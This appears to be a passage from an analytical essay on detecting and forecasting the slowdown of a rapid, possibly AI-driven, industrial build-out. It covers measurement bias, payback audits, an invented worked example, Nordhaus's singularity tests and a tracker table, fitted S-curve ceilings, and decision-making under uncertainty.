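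Counting errors can make growth appear to slow as a system gets larger, even when there is no damping. If this year's count is too high, the system looks larger than it is and its growth to next year looks smaller. A count that is too low does the opposite. *Dynamics of a goshawk population across half a century* reports a slope of −0.22 between growth and the logarithm of population size. Simulated populations that grew exponentially had an average slope of −0.11, so half of the apparent damping could have been an artefact.

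This bias is worst when the readings are close together. If a system doubles in a year and its monthly counts have independent errors of 5%, the plot will on average show the annual growth rate falling from 0.90 to 0.49, although it stays at 0.69. With yearly counts over six doublings, the false slope is negligible because the changes in size are much larger than the errors. Plotting each growth rate against the average of the two counts used to calculate it removes most of the bias.

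Short records are also unreliable. *Weak evidence of density dependent population regulation* cites a study by Holyoak and Lawton, who detected damping in 10 of 17 12-year wildlife records but in only 5 of 15 8-year records. They counted a detection if any of six tests was positive. If the tests were independent and each had a 5% false-alarm rate, at least one would give a false alarm 26% of the time, so the 33% detection rate for the shorter records is barely better than chance.

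Orr, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Growth-density inversion in Escherichia coli reveals superlinear, not sublinear, density dependence*, avoided the problem by reversing the experiment. They grew bacteria in vessels from which pumps removed a fixed share of the contents per hour, and waited for each population to settle. A settled population grows exactly as fast as the pumps remove it, so they could choose the growth rate and measure the size that went with it. The results fitted the formula

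g = r(1 − (N/K)^θ)

with θ at about 4.6, where the logistic curve has θ = 1. Growth of this kind is only 4% slower at half the ceiling, and the inflection comes at 69% of the ceiling. Many field studies had found the opposite pattern, a steep early fall, but Orr and colleagues warn that noisy data readily produce that pattern by themselves.

In an industrial version, several similar regions would each export a different fixed share of their new machines, and researchers would record the size at which each region settled. This would take years, and at least some regions would have to come close to their local ceilings.

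### Payback audits

A payback audit calculates how long each sector needs to produce the equivalent of its own capital, including everything its suppliers use. The growth rate can't exceed one divided by the longest payback time. The auditor needs physical records of what new plants contain, consume and produce, and should repeat the calculation at least once per doubling. An average over all existing plants is a poor substitute because it lags. If payback rises by a tenth with each doubling, the average takes more than another doubling to reach the value that new plants already have.

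Audits of new projects can warn of a slowdown several doublings ahead when the affected sector is small. Copper mining accounts for so little of all capital that even a twentyfold rise in the capital needed per tonne would barely change output figures, but an audit of new mines would reveal it immediately. Auditors can also separate learning from damping by repeatedly recalculating the payback time of one unchanged reference design. Any increase in that time comes from worse sites or longer supply lines, even if better machines hide the effect in output figures.

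An auditor can create false damping by changing how they treat wear. *The AI Industrial Explosion* points out that buildings and pipelines mostly decay with age, whereas moving parts wear out with use, and that much of the depreciation in official statistics is obsolescence. Switching from age to use between two audits would lower the calculated growth rate even if the machines were the same. The auditor should also recalculate the Von Neumann rate for the whole economy at each audit, because the limit from one sector can be far above the rate the economy can reach.

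### An invented example

In an invented example, a system's output quadruples from 1 unit to 4, while payback in its slowest sector rises from 1.0 to 1.3 years. The upper limit on growth falls by 23%, from 1.00 to 0.77 per year, and the shortest possible doubling time rises from 8.3 to 10.8 months.

If the system always grows as fast as this limit allows, at least three rules fit both audits. The growth rate may fall linearly with size, as (14 − N)/13, which makes the curve logistic with a ceiling of 14. The other two rules have no ceiling. Payback may rise linearly with size, as 0.9 + 0.1N, or follow a power law, N^0.189, so that each doubling of output raises payback by 14%.

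| Forecast from the second audit | Straight-line fall in growth rate | Straight-line rise in payback | Power-law rise in payback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output after 1 year | 7.6 | 7.9 | 8.2 |
| Payback after 1 year | 2.0 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years |
| Output after 3 years | 12.7 | 19.7 | 27.1 |
| Output after 10 years | 14 | 77 | 461 |
| Inflection | In 10 months | None | None |

After a year, the highest and lowest forecasts differ by 8% for output but by 36% for payback. A third audit could therefore rule out some of the rules while output figures would still barely distinguish them.

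The audits need to be accurate. A 5% error in each could easily put the ceiling under the first rule anywhere from 12 to 18. The real slowdown could also be smaller than 23%. If the rest of the economy takes another 0.67 years to reproduce, as in Binder's model with free energy, adding the two reproduction times gives a 15% fall in the growth rate, from 0.60 to 0.51.

### The next site and the next delivery

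Builders normally have a list of sites they could use next. Ranking those sites by the capital each needs per tonne of metal, hectare of usable land or megawatt of grid connection gives a forecast of capital needs at sizes the system hasn't reached. Forecasting three doublings ahead requires surveying sites with seven times the capacity already in use. Capital needs are best measured in equipment and energy, because a shortage can double the price of land without making it any harder to build on.

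A survey can still miss a sudden jump in costs, such as the one that might come when miners run out of distinct copper minerals. It can also cause needless alarm about an input that is a tiny part of total capital. Adding the new costs to the production accounts shows how much they matter.

Manufacturers' order books show equipment shortages. The waiting time for a machine is roughly the backlog divided by yearly deliveries, so a manufacturer with 600 transformers left to deliver and a rate of 1,200 a year has a six-month wait. The delay formula used earlier for construction times converts a longer wait into a lower growth rate. The warning comes about one waiting time before output growth slows, because machines ordered today add nothing to output until they arrive.

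A backlog can also shrink because buyers have lost interest, as the collapse in American reactor orders showed. A long backlog may exaggerate demand if worried buyers place the same order with several manufacturers, or if developers request grid connections for data centres they never build. Counting only orders with large deposits would remove some of these duplicate and speculative requests. If one owner controls the whole supply chain, there may be no orders to count, and an auditor would need the owner's production schedule instead.

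*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) proposes using data on chip plants, power supply and supply chains to compare the growth of chip-making, power and data with that of capital. If power grows half as fast as capital for a long time, each doubling of capital brings only 41% more power, and power may become a bottleneck.

Better technology can make this kind of ratio misleading. Data centres' electricity use is growing only about 0.15 times as fast as AI computing capacity, but much of the difference comes from newer chips doing more computation per watt.

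### The first region and an independent ceiling

A build-out would probably start in a few places and spread. If the first region is three years ahead of the others, it may slow three years before they do, while total output still doubles on schedule. Detecting that early slowdown requires figures for each region, preferably including the cost of new plants. Output alone could mislead, because a planner may stop expanding an old region when building elsewhere is cheaper. The first region may also be an imperfect guide to later ones, since it may have had better land or ore.

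Production in an old oil region can also start growing again. Oil & Gas Journal's *Post-Hubbert challenge is to find new methods to predict production, EUR* reports that Hubbert's method underestimated future production in the Permian Basin and the San Joaquin Valley, two of the five largest American oil provinces. The Permian Basin produced 333 million barrels in 2000, and shale drilling has since raised its yearly output more than sixfold.

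Geology, land area or heat can provide an independent estimate of the ceiling before growth begins. Hubbert's successful forecast for American oil depended on such an estimate, which the production figures could not have supplied. When Cleveland and Kaufmann fitted a logistic curve to American production up to 1988, a standard measure of fit varied only between 0.988 and 0.991 across assumed ceilings of 160 to 250 billion barrels. *Using growth curves to forecast regional resource recovery* concludes that curve-fitting tends to underestimate recoverable resources, and that the uncertainty is wider than analysts usually assume.

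An independent estimate covers only the resources and methods people know about, so it should come with a list of the substitutes and new territories that could raise it.

### Nordhaus's tests for an acceleration

An observer needs to know whether a build-out has started before asking when it will slow. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2021) devised tests for a lasting acceleration, with growth above 20% a year as his threshold. In his model, rapidly improving computers and software replace labour. Capital's share of income then rises towards 100%, and growth accelerates because capital produces more capital.

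The Stanford Digital Economy Lab has since updated the tests in a public tracker, *Tracking the economic singularity*. The table gives Nordhaus's results and the tracker's ratings from 1 July 2026.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result | Stanford tracker, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Ambiguous | Not used, hard to measure |
| Productivity growth speeds up | Negative | Neutral |
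| Capital's share of income rises | Positive, but about 100 years away | Strong evidence |
| Capital rises ever faster relative to output | Negative | Not used, could point either way |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Positive, but over 100 years away | Mild for equipment, strong for software and research |
| Official statistics miss large productivity gains | Negative | Not yet used, hard to measure |

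The century-long waiting times are the weakest part of Nordhaus's results. He extended the recent rise in capital's income share, about half a percentage point a year, until it reached 80%, the level at which growth passed 20% in his simulation. But growth there rises slowly for decades and then rapidly, so a straight line through the early years would place that threshold too late. In an online discussion of the paper, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one commenter also objected that it relies on a small amount of fairly short-term data.

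The Stanford tracker has 12 indicators, including interest rates and electricity generation. In July it rated two as strong evidence, four as mild and six as neutral, and found no decisive sign of a transformation. It rates an indicator as at least mild if the latest value is above 80% of simulated values, so chance alone would produce two or three such ratings. Six indicators received them, which is more than chance would produce, but several of the tracker's indicators overlap. The simulations also hold each trend flat from 2010, so a rise that began long before modern AI can count as evidence.

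Two of the neutral indicators are especially relevant to a build-out. They estimate how much of the spending on a product goes to capital instead of workers, counting the whole supply chain. A figure of 100% would mean a complete self-replicating loop, much like a closure share of 100%, though monopoly profits could raise the figure without any automation. For electronics, the figure is flat or falling slightly.

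The Stanford Digital Economy Lab dropped the ratio of capital to output because it expects full automation to lower the ratio eventually, as each machine produces more. Once a build-out is under way, a rising ratio would mean that payback times are getting longer, so the trend that Nordhaus took as a sign of coming acceleration could instead be a sign of damping.

### What an early fitted ceiling is worth

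Sandberg and colleagues first suggest not forecasting from fitted S-curves. They admit that businesses and governments can't always wait for certainty, so their main remedy is to learn as much as possible about the mechanism. An epidemic, for example, can't infect more people than there are. But if the population mixes evenly, the epidemic starts to shrink once a fraction 1 − 1/R is immune, where R is the number of people each case would infect if nobody were immune. If R is 3, that fraction is two thirds. Knowing how growth stops gives a better estimate than knowing only the size of the population. In an industrial build-out, total land area would give an outer limit, and a map of sunshine, ore and permits would give a more realistic one.

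They treat a ceiling fitted before the inflection as a lower bound if damping sets in gradually, growing in proportion to size or faster, because noise usually makes such an estimate too low. If damping is already steep when the system is small, they treat the estimate as an upper bound.

This advice is reasonable while the data show no real slowdown. Once they do, the opposite advice can be right, because a logistic fit extends the fall in the growth rate as a straight line. That line reaches zero too soon if the true fall is steep at first and then flattens, and too late if the fall starts gently and steepens.

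When the true ceiling K is 100 and growth rates are measured without error at sizes N = 5 and N = 20, a logistic fit gives a ceiling of 57 if the true damping function is 1 − √(N/K). It gives 404 if the function is 1 − (N/K)², which slows growth only gently at first. A planner who took 404 as a lower bound would expect a ceiling at least four times the true one. How to interpret a fitted ceiling depends on the mechanism that slows growth, and on whether the fitted slowdown is larger than the noise.

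Theodore Modis suggests fitting the curve several times with different weights on the data and keeping the highest ceiling. This offsets the usual tendency to estimate the ceiling too low, but makes the error worse when damping sets in late.

### Combining forecasts and choosing what to do

A forecaster who can't tell which curve is right can publish a probability for each. In the invented example, suppose the forecaster uses the mechanism to assign 30% to the straight-line fall in growth, 30% to the straight-line rise in payback and 40% to the power law. Averaging the forecasts for year ten with these weights gives 212 units, which matches none of the three forecasts. It is more useful to report a 30% chance of about 14 units, a 30% chance of 77 and a 40% chance of 461.

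New data then change each curve's weight in proportion to how well that curve predicted the data. Liu and colleagues recommend choosing the experiment on which rival models disagree most, which here means measuring payback time. If output after one year is 8.0 units, with an error of 5%, the weights become 20%, 37% and 43%, which hardly helps tell the curves apart. If payback time is 1.6 years, with the same error, the first curve's weight falls to almost zero and the other two become 53% and 47%.

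That calculation assumes the first two audits are exact, so a real forecaster should be slower to rule out a curve. The forecaster should also give some weight to an abrupt stop, which none of the three curves includes.

A government can make decisions before it knows whether growth is exponential or logistic. Suppose it is choosing how much mining and grid capacity to prepare for year three, when the system may need 13, 20 or 27 units. Each unused unit costs 1 and each missing unit costs 2. For a further cost of 1, the government can reserve sites and permits for seven more units, and decide after next year's audit whether to build on them.

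| Prepared now | Loss if 13 are needed | Loss if 20 are needed | Loss if 27 are needed | Weighted average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 units | 0 | 14 | 28 | 15.4 |
| 20 units | 7 | 0 | 14 | 7.7 |
| 27 units | 14 | 7 | 0 | 6.3 |
| 20 units and an option on 7 more | 8 | 1 | 1 | 3.1 |

The last choice is not the best under any single curve, but it has the lowest average loss and the smallest worst-case loss. It works only if the audit can distinguish the curves in time and builders can finish the extra seven units in the two years that remain. If construction takes longer, the government has to commit earlier and accept a larger possible loss.

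### Temporary shortages and missing data

Many shortages end when suppliers expand, so a bottleneck indicator could give a false alarm every few months. Measuring the capital needed per unit after deliveries catch up helps distinguish a temporary shortage from a lasting constraint. If it returns to its old level, the shortage was temporary. A temporary shortage that stops growth for a year delays the rest of the curve by a year but doesn't lower its ceiling. If each new mine or power line still needs more capital than the last, the system's size is making further expansion harder.

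Waiting for this evidence before acting sacrifices a lot of growth in a system that doubles annually. Planners could start developing a substitute as soon as a shortage appears, but take the more drastic step of revising the ceiling only if costs stay high through another doubling. A series of temporary shortages can slow growth for as long as a permanent one, so an auditor should record how much each shortage reduces growth, even if it soon ends.

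Missing data is the harder problem. Owners may hide a slowdown from investors, and governments may hide their industrial capacity from rivals. In *Measuring AI's economic impact* (Gulf Times), Diane Coyle describes an "information vacuum" about AI and finds the industry's own efforts to fill it useful but limited. She proposes energy consumption as one of the main indicators.

Outsiders could measure some of this without the owners' help, using satellite images of mines, construction sites and solar fields. A gigawatt of Binder's solar film covers 25 square kilometres, so its area would give a fair estimate of the power supply. Repeated images would show how long new plants take to build and whether the first region has stopped expanding. But images would not show how much equipment is inside a factory or how often it breaks down, so a proper payback audit needs access to company records.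 Governments could demand that access in return for land, permits or grid connections, but a government that runs the build-out itself would have to agree to outside inspection.
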